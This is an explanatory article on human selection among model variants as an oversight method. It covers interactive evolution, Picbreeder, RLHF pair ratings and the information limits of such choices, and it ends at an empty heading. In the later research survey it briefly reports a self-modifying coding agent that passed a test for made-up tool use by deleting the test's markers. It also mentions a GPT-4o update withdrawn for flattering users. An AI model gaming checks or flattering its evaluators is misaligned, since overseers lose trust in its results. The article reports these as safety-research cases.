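# Human selection among model variants as a way of overseeing AI

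## Background: breeding programs by choice, and training models on preferences

Human selection among model variants is a way of steering an AI system in which people try several variants, or versions of a model or program that behave differently, then keep, copy or release the one they choose and drop the rest. Most human steering of language models compares individual answers instead of whole models. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, a judgment called a pair rating, and developers train the model on large numbers of these ratings.

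Choosing among whole variants has a longer history than training models on preferences, but nearly all of it is outside language models. Since the 1980s, people have bred pictures, melodies, product designs and robot behaviours on computers by picking the ones they liked. Researchers call this interactive evolution. Few experiments have compared the two methods on language models, so claims about what selection would do there rest on calculation and analogy as well as measurement.

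### The loop of interactive evolution

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods that improve a set of candidates by repeatedly varying them and selecting among them. Normally a formula, called the fitness function, scores each candidate. In interactive evolution, a person evaluates the candidates instead. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, defines the field this way and traces it to a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins.

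A programmer first decides how to encode the objects, as a list of numbers or a short piece of code from which the computer can build each one. The computer makes several random variations of a code, builds the object that each describes, and shows the objects on the screen. The person picks one or two from this choice set, judging only the finished objects and not their codes. The computer then copies the codes of the chosen objects with new random changes and shows the offspring. Each such round is a generation.

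Dawkins wrote the program for the book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) and named its creatures biomorphs. *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* explains that nine numbers, the genes, controlled how the computer drew a branching tree. A parent stood in the middle of the screen, surrounded by fourteen offspring, each slightly different because a gene had gone up or down by a small amount. The user clicked on one, which moved to the centre and produced fourteen offspring of its own. After enough clicks, the trees looked like insects and flowers. Dawkins later added seven more genes, including genes for body segments and mirror symmetry, and the range of shapes a user could breed grew dramatically, because users can only breed shapes that the genes can encode.

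Karl Sims brought the method to computer graphics in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991). He bred three-dimensional plants from 21 genes, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The program copied each gene from parent to child and, with probability *m*, added a random amount to it between −*d* and *d*. Useful settings were *m* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.4, far above mutation rates in nature. At those settings, a child differs from its parent in about four genes on average (21 × 0.2 = 4.2), and fewer than one child in a hundred is an exact copy.

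For images, Sims replaced the list of numbers with a formula that computes a colour for every pixel. A mutation could swap one function for another, wrap the formula in a new function or duplicate part of it, so formulas could grow and the space of possible images had no fixed dimension. Ordinary genetic algorithms work with 100 to 1,000 candidates or more, but Sims used 20 to 40 because a person had to look at them. One or two were then allowed to reproduce. Acceptable plants took 5 to 20 generations, and interesting images often took at least 10 to 40.

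Users of that system usually gave up trying to understand why a formula produced its image, and they didn't need to know in order to choose. This makes the method attractive for judging neural networks, but also risky, because a person can breed something for forty generations without knowing how it works. The program also estimated how long each formula would take to compute and discarded the slow ones before the user saw them, so some of the selection was automatic from the start.

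The method suits goals that people recognise but cannot write down. An engineer can express an error as a number for an algorithm to minimise, but nobody can do that for a cheerful face or a pleasant hearing-aid setting. The user only has to compare each output with what they have in mind, and Takagi gives two reasons why rough comparisons are enough. Outputs that the user cannot tell apart count as equally good, so the target is a region rather than a point. In simulations that used measured fluctuations in human judgment, this kind of noise also did little harm to the search.

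In one comparison from the survey, subjects used three lamps to light a computer-generated figure of a woman to give an intended impression. They could set each lamp's position, brightness and on/off state by hand or breed the settings by choice. Breeding helped people with little or no experience of lighting design but gave experienced designers no significant benefit, apparently because they had explicit intentions and could carry them out directly. So the case for choosing is strongest when people can judge a result but cannot specify it.

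Users can also breed without a target, as Sims noted, by choosing whatever looks interesting. People came to use Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, in this way. Either way, users get tired, which Takagi says limits normal use to 10 or 20 generations.

### How pair ratings train a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. A language model trained only on internet text continues whatever text it receives, so developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers until it answers questions too. Then they collect preferences. For example, a user might write in a panic about a presentation tomorrow. One answer briskly tells the user to practise and stop overthinking, while another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. A rater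 picks one, and the developers store the prompt, both answers and the choice.

From many such records they train a reward model, usually a modified copy of the language model itself, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The common way of tying the numbers to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score *r*(A) and answer B the score *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

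P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and predicts that 88% of choices will go to A when A scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a rater who thought both answers were bad and picked the less bad one leaves the same record as a rater who thought both were excellent.

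The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person has to read these answers. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and optimizing too hard for its score produces answers that score well but that people don't like, so developers also limit how far the language model can move from its starting point. This procedure, known as RLHF, is now one part of the training that follows a model's initial training. Much of the rest is now reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

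The two traditions are more alike than their different terms suggest. Takagi contrasted two ways of using human taste. The "analytical" approach builds a model of the person's preferences and optimises against it, while the "synthetic" approach puts the person directly into the loop as a black box. Training a reward model on pairwise ratings is the analytical approach on a very large scale. Sims had already suggested in 1991 saving all of users' choices and building a system that learned from them what makes an image succeed. In practice, the methods differ in whether people choose a single answer or a whole variant, and in whether the choice takes effect directly or through a learned predictor.

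### Where people already choose among variants

People already select among language models, under other names. In an A/B test, a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour or ratings. OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o this way in 2025, but soon withdrew it because it flattered users. On the public site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users compare responses from two anonymous models, and their votes are used to rank the models. When training produces several candidate versions, the developer's staff also try them out and choose one to release.

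None of these is interactive evolution in the full sense, because engineers make a few variants on purpose and a generation can last months. Arena is a mixed case, since each vote compares two answers and only the combined votes provide evidence about a model.

### The proposal of 2020 and what followed

The idea that human selection might serve safety comes from *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020). The paper is about open-ended search, meaning algorithms that keep producing new and varied things instead of closing in on one target. The designer of such a system has only indirect influence over the results. The experimenter's goals include avoiding harmful results, but the algorithm rewards something else, perhaps survival or novelty. The agents that emerge may pursue something different again, much as natural selection favored reproduction and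 produced humans who like sugar and use birth control.

Having a person pick the parents can narrow the gap between what the experimenter wants and what the algorithm rewards, because the person can apply those wishes without having to write them down. The agents' own aims are harder to select for, because the person sees them only as far as they show in behaviour.

Ecoffet and colleagues briefly propose human input as "one hope" for making open-ended search safer. People might perform the selection, change the incentives during a run, stop an agent that is about to do harm, or continue breeding from what the search has produced. Their evidence came from a 2014 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, which combined interactive evolution with novelty search, an algorithm that rewards being different from what came before. Human input made that search more efficient, but Ecoffet and colleagues left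 it to others to study whether it could also make the products safer.

They acknowledged that interactive search can require an impractical amount of human effort, so someone has to find out which kinds of human input help most for the effort involved. To scale it up, they suggested guiding the evolution with learned models of human preference, which had worked in reinforcement learning. That would make the method practical by having a reward model choose in place of people, but the method would then also have the weaknesses of reward models.

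The same paper describes another limit on selection, which would remain even if people had unlimited patience. A person can reject a variant only after it exists and has done something. This is harmless when the variants are pictures, but a robot controller could wreck the robot before anyone can vote against it. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore treat searching for good designs without ever trying a catastrophic one as a separate research task.

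Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and a Russian programme bred foxes for tameness in about 30 generations, so animals produced by an open-ended process like evolution can respond well to later shaping. But an attempt to raise honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads devastated Australian ecosystems without solving the problem they were released to solve. Breeders decide which of their penned animals reproduce, but nobody decided this for the bees or toads once they were loose, so the analogy supports human selection among AI models only while people control how the models are copied.

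Later work has taken up parts of the proposal, and Clune and Lehman were among the researchers who pursued its idea of using learned models. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two items was more similar to a third, and used the answers to teach an algorithm what people regard as different. The algorithm then searched for good results that were also varied in that sense. In the image experiments, a model trained on earlier human judgments replaced the human labellers. In a blind study, people preferred the resulting sets of images 58% of the time, against 32% for sets that the same image generator produced by plain sampling and automatic scoring. This supports the claim that a learned model can guide a varied search towards what people like. The study did not test safety, and the model had learned to judge similarity, not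 harm. *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026) goes further by having a model that handles images and text choose among simulated soft robots by how "adorably" or "weirdly" they move, with a small human experiment for comparison.

Meanwhile, AI researchers have begun using evolution as a tool, mostly with no person in the loop. In systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best become parents of the next generation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) recounts an example of the danger from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose coding agents modify themselves. One descendant got a perfect score on a test meant to detect made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which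 failures arose without an attacker and later selection determined whether they stayed active.

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts a person back into such a loop, with an interface that lets an expert suggest a change to a program, merge two programs, or ban one from having further offspring. In a study with 12 participants, the interface improved people's understanding of what the population was doing and lowered their mental workload, compared with an existing display. The study did not measure the quality or safety of the final programs. In a longer demonstration, a co-author used the system for about 16 hours over seven days, moving from active steering to mostly watching.

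The most direct successor in safety research is an argument rather than an experiment. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that people filter which products of an open-ended system carry over into the next round, and add that these will become too numerous and complex for human reviewers to keep up with. They also point out that a system that keeps producing novelty will, by definition, produce things that a reviewer's current knowledge predicts less and less well. A reviewer's approval of a parent is therefore weak evidence about its distant descendants.

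The hope of 2020 remains largely untested six years later, because none of these works measures whether human choice among variants makes the survivors safer. The older record of interactive evolution and the recent cases with language models are still enough to answer parts of the question. These include whether choosing among variants gives developers a richer signal than pair ratings do, and whether such choices are easier to manipulate, since a variant can win by pleasing the chooser without serving them. They also include which faults a variant can carry through every round because no one has a reason to reject it.

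## What Picbreeder's users found by choosing without a fixed goal

Picbreeder's users bred pictures and left the results for strangers to breed further. The site opened in August 2007 and had disappeared by about 2016. Nobody set its users a target, yet they found skulls, butterflies and cars in a space of pictures made up almost entirely of meaningless blobs. Some researchers concluded that people found these things because they weren't looking for them. That claim matters for steering AI by choosing among variants, because developers usually know at least part of what they want and much of what they want to avoid.

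### How the site worked

Every picture came from a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network, as Secretan, Beato and colleagues explain in *Picbreeder* (2011). For each pixel, the computer gave the network the pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and the network returned a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Each node in the network applied a simple function, such as a sine wave or a bell-shaped Gaussian curve, to a weighted sum of its inputs. Sine waves can produce stripes because they repeat, and a Gaussian curve can produce symmetry because it has the same value at equal distances on either side of its centre.

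An algorithm called NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies) made the offspring. It started with tiny networks, and mutations changed their weights and sometimes added a node or a connection, so a line of pictures could grow more intricate for as long as people kept breeding it. By 2011, the average published picture came from a network of about 50 nodes and 147 connections.

A user saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one to 14 of them as parents of the next 15. Users could also ask for a fresh set of offspring, go back a generation, or adjust the size of mutations with a slider. Once satisfied, they published a single picture. Anyone else could then start a new line of evolution from it, which is called branching. The site copied the published network into the new session and kept the original unchanged.

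On Picbreeder, users with different tastes could each start their own branch. An earlier site, Living Image, had instead pooled its visitors' votes and bred a new generation after every 300 votes. It completed 25 generations in 14 months, and voters who wanted different things could cancel each other out. Branching also saved effort. One user needed 40 generations to breed an attractive picture from a random start, but only 14 to breed a new landscape from a picture that already had a shoreline and a skyline.

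### What three years of choosing produced

By August 2010 the site had received more than 85,000 visits, and over 155,000 selections had produced over 7,500 published pictures, 827 of them made by the researchers. Secretan and colleagues also generated some pictures by letting the computer choose parents at random, for about as many generations as users typically took. The results had more structure than random pixels but resembled nothing familiar. The comparison was informal, with a handful of pictures and no measurements, but it suggests that the networks' built-in tendency toward symmetry and repetition was not enough to produce faces and animals without human selection.

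Published pictures took an average of 20.31 generations in their final session, with a median of 11. The average rises to 151.16 when all the sessions of their ancestors are counted. About 88% of pictures were branches of earlier ones. The site's top-rated category held 763 pictures, each with at least three ratings and an average rating of 3.0 or more. Of these, 98.03% had taken more than 20 generations, the most normally expected from one person, according to Takagi's survey, so few could have come from one person working alone for an ordinary session.

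Branching let users evolve pictures for more generations than one person could, but pictures with more generations behind them were rated hardly any higher. The 98% is therefore not evidence that longer evolution made better pictures. Top-rated pictures had an average of 153.92 generations behind them, hardly more than the average for all published pictures. Among pictures with at least one rating, the correlation between generations and average rating was 0.088, so generations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings (0.088² ≈ 0.008). Network size predicted ratings only slightly better. The average picture received 1.37 ratings, so noise may have hidden part of a real relationship, but a strong one would probably still have shown.

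The records also suggest that keeping unpopular pictures was wise. Top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated offspring, compared with 0.09 for pictures in general, so they were worth promoting as parents. But most top-rated pictures did not have a top-rated parent, so the site would have lost many later ones if users had bred only from top-rated pictures.

Besides the ratings, Picbreeder has a record of which pictures users branched from. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) uses a picture's published descendants to measure its success. Users tend to branch from pictures that interest them, and they are unlikely to publish the result unless they have managed to change it in an interesting way. The measure therefore combines how much people liked a picture with how well it responded to further breeding, whereas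 a star rating covers only how much they liked it.

Most visitors, however, never bred anything. Just over 500 people had registered by 2010, and ten of them published more than half of the top-rated pictures. One user published over 2,500 pictures, about a third of the collection. The median active user influenced nobody else through branching. Picbreeder's discoveries were largely the work of a few enthusiasts. That does no harm to a collection of pictures, but a developer who used such a site to learn what the public thinks of a model would learn mostly what the enthusiasts think. The statistics also leave out sessions that users abandoned, so they don't show how often users found nothing worth keeping.

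### From an alien face to a car

Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, bred a picture of a car on the site without meaning to. As Stanley recounts in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley branched from an alien face that another user had published, hoping to get more alien faces. After some generations the eyes moved down the face and began to look like wheels, so Stanley followed the new shape and published a car. The person who bred the face had no car in mind, and Stanley would never have chosen a face as the starting point for one.

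The Skull, one of the site's best-known pictures, has a similar history. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, report that chains of users bred the Skull over 74 generations and the Car over 106. The surviving part of the archive holds 9,758 published pictures with their ancestry. In it, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, trace a car back through a frog and an eye to a face.

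Researchers call such ancestors stepping stones. Stanley claims that stepping stones almost never resemble what they lead to, so "you can only find things by not looking for them". The lineages are real, but people who wanted to make this point selected them. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) retell the story of the car in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes they chose from 90 submissions because the results had surprised someone. Such a collection can show that these leaps happen, but not how common they are. Picbreeder also had lineages without any leap. Secretan and colleagues show eight faces, each descended from the one before, that simply become more detailed and easier to recognise.

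### Breeding the same pictures on purpose

A search that rewards resemblance to a skull should discard the skull's ancestors if they look nothing like a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this by trying to breed six Picbreeder pictures again as fixed targets. They kept the same algorithm and the same kind of network but used a formula to choose the parents. They also raised the number of pictures in each generation from 15 to 150 and ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run.

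The formula compared each candidate with the target at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels. It looked at the grey value of every pixel and at the change in grey between neighbouring pixels. If one of these features has the value *c* in the candidate and *t* in the target, the difference between them is

d = 1 − e^(−5|*c* − *t*|).

The candidate's fitness is 1 − *E*², where *E* is the average of these differences over all features, so a perfect copy scores 1. Woolley and Stanley counted a run as successful if it scored above 0.75, which they equate to an average error of 5.75%.

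| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | none |

A full run of the automated search could examine 4.5 million pictures (30,000 × 150), while the users who bred the Skull would have seen about 1,100 along its line of descent (74 × 15). When the search succeeded, its networks were bigger than the originals, usually two to four times as big for the two simplest targets.

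Woolley and Stanley checked whether the formula was at fault by giving the search the correct wiring for the simplest target and leaving it only the connection weights to find, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They add that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have made things worse, because the ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations and would have been given even lower scores. The algorithm was also capable of drawing a skull, since it had already drawn this one.

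People, like formulas, seem to fail when they select toward a fixed target. Woolley and Stanley report that even a person finds it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch, and that users who came to Picbreeder with a definite picture in mind often found it frustrating. People's ability to see where a picture might lead may therefore not be the only reason they did better than a formula.

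This also exposes the weak point of the comparison. Picbreeder's users could stop at any picture they liked, and the researchers picked their targets afterwards from thousands of results, whereas the formula had to reach one particular picture. A golf ball always comes to rest on some blade of grass, and a golfer who then tries to hit the same blade will nearly always miss, but this doesn't show that golfers should stop aiming. Woolley and Stanley partly accept this, suggesting that Picbreeder's real achievement was to keep producing interesting pictures and that nobody should judge it by its ability to repeat one. A fairer test, which they did not run, would give both methods the same budget and count how many pictures people found worth keeping.

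### Whether the goal was the obstacle

Later work has narrowed the claim. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the task of matching pictures that Picbreeder's users had bred. They used a quality diversity algorithm, which keeps the best example of each of many types, so a picture that matches the target badly can survive if it is the best of its type. The algorithm far outperformed ordinary search towards the same kind of target. So a search with a fixed target can do well if it doesn't discard everything that looks unlike the target.

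*MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) traces the ancestors of simulated robots evolved under three algorithms. The ancestors of robots produced by MAP-Elites, a quality diversity algorithm, covered much more of the space of possible designs. The variety and quality of the ancestors also predicted how well the final robots performed. This is a correlation, but it fits what Picbreeder's ratings suggested about unpopular parents.

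Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the Skull by aiming for it directly. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, they trained a network to draw it by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which adjusts every weight to reduce the error. The copy looked identical to the original, but its internal workings were very different. The method failed on the wiring that users had evolved and succeeded only after the researchers had rearranged the network into regular layers. The failures of 2011 therefore came partly from the search method. But gradient descent started with the finished picture and a network adapted from the one that drew it, and Picbreeder's users had neither. A fixed target is better suited to copying a discovery than to making one.

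Stanley's argument is strongest when nobody knows which steps lead to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of progress towards it helps in choosing what to do next. Closeness to the goal is a poor guide until the last few steps.

A 2014 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, which Ecoffet and colleagues cited in their safety proposal, separates the effect of having a goal from the effect of scoring by nearness to it. Woolley and Stanley evolved networks to drive a simulated robot through a maze full of dead ends. When the computer rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, only 4 of 30 runs solved the harder maze within 250,000 trials, because the dead ends were near the exit. Novelty search, which rewards robots for ending up somewhere new, needed an average of 33,320 trials.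 When the computer instead rewarded progress along the correct route, the goal-driven search also worked, needing an average of 26,954 trials.

People did about as well when they chose the robots themselves and could ask the computer to refine a promising one, taking 24,447 trials on average. When they could also request a batch of novel robots to choose from, the average dropped to 7,481. These people knew the goal throughout and could see the whole maze. Having a fixed objective did them no harm, because they could pass over a robot that ended near the exit and keep one that had just learned to turn a corner. The six people who used the combined method already knew about novelty search and evolutionary algorithms, so ordinary users might do less well.

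Stanley's slogan is therefore too strong. Searches go wrong when they score every candidate by resemblance or nearness to the goal and discard the low scorers. People with a goal in mind can still avoid this mistake if they can tell which odd-looking variants are promising, and an algorithm can avoid it by keeping a varied archive. Choosing without a goal is most clearly better when people want something good and don't much mind what it is.

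### When some outcomes must never occur

Developers who oversee an AI system want it to be useful, perhaps in ways they haven't thought of, but they also need it never to do certain things. Picbreeder had no such requirement because a bad picture was harmless. Its record shows that people choosing freely can find good things in a huge space, but it gives no reason to expect that they will avoid the bad ones.

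The leaps that make free choice productive also make it hard to control. Nothing about the alien face suggested that a car would descend from it, and a program's descendants may be just as hard to foresee. People can reject a harmful variant when they see it, but a long lineage will probably produce one. A line of 151 generations, the Picbreeder average, with 15 variants in each, contains 2,265 variants. If one variant in a thousand were unacceptable, independently of the others, the chance of meeting at least one would be 1 − 0.999^2265, or about 90%. The rate is invented for illustration, and real variants are related to each other, so the true figure could differ a lot. If a program can do damage while people are testing it, even one unacceptable variant may be too great a risk.

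Passing over a variant doesn't remove it. Picbreeder kept every published picture, and its front page showed a random selection to give neglected ones another chance. This policy suited exploration, but applied to hazardous programs it would leave each one available to the next user with different tastes. Branching worked so well on Picbreeder because users never had to settle their disagreements. To rule a variant out, someone must delete it or forbid others to branch from it, and that takes a rule that binds every user, including those who disagree with it.

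Such a rule need not do the damage that fixed targets did in 2011, because it removes some candidates and leaves people free to choose among the others, whereas a target ranks every candidate by its resemblance to one thing. A rule that is too broad can still do harm, because it may remove a harmless variant that would have led to something valuable, and nobody can recognise such variants in advance. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that help people build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and may share, and progress suffers. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know what the right balance is.

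They do suggest how to measure the loss. Researchers could give a quality diversity algorithm a list of image types to produce and another that it must never produce well, then see how much of the first list it can complete without producing anything on the second well. A simpler version would collect as many different robot behaviours as possible without trying one that crashes into a wall. Even enthusiasts for open-ended systems accept that this kind of problem needs solving. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats safety as part of the minimum specification for any system worth building, and warns that the solutions may depend on the system's design, so researchers should work on both together.

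The obvious compromise is to apply the prohibitions first and let people choose freely among the variants that pass. Sims's program could filter out slow formulas this way because it could estimate the computing time without drawing the picture. To screen out dangerous variants the same way, a developer needs a test that predicts harm before a variant can cause any.

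## Does choosing among variants tell more than rating pairs?

People who choose among variants judge whole models, decide directly which ones survive, and often see more than two options at once. Each of these three differences from pair rating can occur without the others. For example, a rater can rank nine single answers, and a tester can compare just two whole models. So even if showing more options helps, that isn't a reason to judge whole models.

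### What people judge, what they see and what their choice does

OpenAI had already moved away from plain pair ratings with InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, to collect comparisons faster. The developers then split each ranking into pairs, six for four answers and 36 for nine, and trained the reward model on those pairs.

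Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, also used people's ratings to determine how a conversation continued. They had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four models and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant never saw. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, and the participant rated two of its answers at every later turn. The researchers told the models to keep answers within 50 words, so the ratings that determined which model stayed were based on one very short answer from each.

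| Method | What people judge | Options seen at once | What the choice does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair rating | One answer | 2 | Trains a reward model |
| InstructGPT ranking | One answer | 4 to 9 | Trains a reward model |
| PRISM | One answer | Up to 4, then 2 | Picks the model that continues and supplies training data |
| Arena vote | Responses from two models | 2 | Adds to a ranking of models |
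| A/B test | A version of a product in use | 1 per user | Helps a company decide what to release |
| Picbreeder | A whole picture | 15 | Picks the parents of the next generation |

Users in an A/B test do not themselves compare the variants. Picbreeder is also unusual because each of its networks draws exactly one picture, so a user who has seen the picture has seen everything the variant does. Nobody can see everything a language model does, so people choosing between two models always judge them by a sample of their behavior.

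### The most that a choice can carry

Information theory gives an upper limit for each format. A pair rating carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing the best of *K* options carries at most log₂ *K* bits, which is 2 bits for four options and 3.9 for fifteen. A full ranking of *K* options has *K*! possible orders, so it carries at most log₂(*K*!) bits, which is 4.6 bits for four options and 18.5 for nine.

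Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits of information, because many of the pairs follow from others. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A is also above C. This redundancy caused a problem when InstructGPT's developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. After a single pass through the data, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted the training examples too closely and predicted new ones worse. Training on all the pairs from each prompt together solved the problem.

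On the Picbreeder screen that Secretan and colleagues describe, users choose 1 to 14 parents from 15 pictures. This allows 2¹⁵ − 2 = 32,766 different selections, so each screen can convey at most about 15 bits. To reach this limit, users would have to make every possible selection equally often, including selections of nine or ten pictures. A user who always picks one parent conveys at most 3.9 bits per screen.

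Scores could carry even more information. Four PRISM sliders with 100 positions each could carry up to 26.6 bits (4 × log₂ 100) if each position meant something. Kirk and colleagues chose scores partly because developers can turn scores into rankings but can't turn rankings into scores, and partly because scores show how strongly someone prefers an answer. They acknowledge that sliders require more thought, add noise and make different people's answers harder to compare. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores in early experiments, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in artificial tests.

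Raters commonly mark how much better one answer is on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert reports that developers usually reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

More bits don't always make a better model either. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the most positive or most vividly descriptive of four continuations of a passage. People preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 of these choices, which carry at most 10,000 bits, to the original model's text 86% of the time. Training on 20,000 choices gave roughly the same quality. Their summarising task used 60,000 human judgments, so the value of additional choices depends heavily on the task.

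### What noise does to a large choice set

The limits above assume that people choose without error. To see what happens when they don't, suppose that one of *K* options is better than the rest, that it is equally likely to be any of them, and that the others are all equally good. A person picks the standout *w* times as often as any particular one of the others. The chance of picking it is then *w* / (*w* + *K* − 1), and the average information that the choice gives about which option stands out is

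I = log₂ *K* − log₂(*w* + *K* − 1) + *w* log₂ *w* / (*w* + *K* − 1).

The logarithm of *K* is the information a choice would give without errors, and the other two terms subtract the information lost to errors. The table gives the information per choice and per option for three levels of *w*.

| Odds for the standout | Measure | 2 options | 4 options | 15 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | Bits per choice | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
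| 3 to 1 | Bits per option | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.007 |
| 10 to 1 | Bits per choice | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 10 to 1 | Bits per option | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.047 |
| 99 to 1 | Bits per choice | 0.92 | 1.76 | 2.89 |
| 99 to 1 | Bits per option | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

If people prefer the best option to each ordinary one at odds of 3 to 1, a choice among fifteen options gives about half as much information as a choice between two, because people pick one of the fourteen ordinary options 82% of the time. At odds of 99 to 1, they do so only 12% of the time, and the information per choice keeps growing until there are about 27 options. But a pair gives the most information per option in every case.

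Published agreement rates give some idea of which odds are realistic. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs. If two people judge independently and all their disagreement is error, this corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, where random guessing would give 25%. This corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1. Their hired labellers agreed with them only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Measured against the researchers' favourites, the labellers' odds were between 2 and 4 to 1. Some of this disagreement was surely taste rather than error, so these are rough estimates, but odds of 99 to 1 seem unrealistic for comparing similar texts.

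The reliability of a choice depends as much on how similar the options are as on how careful the rater is. In PRISM, two answers from the same model differed less in style and content than answers from different models, and their scores were closer. People should therefore choose more reliably between variants that behave in clearly different ways than between two samples from one model. This is probably the best argument that comparing variants provides more information, and it holds even if people see only two at a time.

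Ziegler and colleagues had a practical reason for showing four texts. A rater has to read the prompt only once however many answers follow, so showing more answers means less reading per answer. By the same calculation, at odds of 10 to 1, four answers give more information per word read than two if the prompt is more than 1.8 times as long as an answer. At 3 to 1, the prompt has to be 18 times as long. With a 1,000-word article and 100-word summaries, raters as consistent as the researchers would get about 30% more information per word from four summaries than from two, while raters at 3 to 1 would do slightly better with two.

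Comparing pictures takes almost none of this effort. A person can take in fifteen small images at a glance and often sees immediately which one stands out, so the information per choice matters more than the information per option. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each prompt, and Lambert notes that their developers train on which ones users select. Fifteen long answers, by contrast, would take many minutes to read, and the table suggests that most of that effort would be wasted unless one answer were obviously better.

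Besides information, breeders need a good parent, and a larger set is more likely to contain one. Suppose one variant in fifteen is outstanding. A user shown all fifteen picks it 18% of the time if the odds of preferring it to any one other variant are 3 to 1, and 88% of the time if they are 99 to 1. A random pair contains it only 13% of the time, so a user shown a pair picks it 10% of the time at the lower odds and 13% at the higher. A large choice set can therefore be right for picking parents even when it would be a poor way to collect training data.

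The odds used here are a special case of the Plackett–Luce model. It gives every option a positive strength and makes the chance of choosing an option equal to its strength divided by the total strength of all the options shown. With two options it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model behind most reward models. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, used it to ask how many rounds of choosing an algorithm needs to find a nearly best item among *n* candidates. If the person only names a winner each time, the number of rounds grows in proportion to

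(*n* / ε²) ln(1/δ),

where ε is the tolerance for choosing something slightly worse than the best and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The number of options shown per round does not appear in the formula. Seeing more options at once helps, but the extra competition for first place cancels the gain. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same result for the harder task of ranking all the candidates.

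This is consistent with the large gains at 99 to 1, because the formula leaves out constant factors and describes the hardest cases, where the candidates are almost equally good. The noisy-choice calculation agrees with the formula in those cases. As the odds approach even, a choice between two options carries a third more information than a choice among four, and four times as much as a choice among fifteen.

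Asking for a ranking does help. Saha and Gopalan show that if people rank their top *m* options, the number of rounds can fall by a factor of about *m*. But a person who ranks all *K* options on a screen must read all of them each round, so the total number of options read stays about the same as with pairs, apart from constant factors. The saving comes from reading fewer prompts, which fits OpenAI's explanation that it used rankings for speed.

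### When an extra option changes the result

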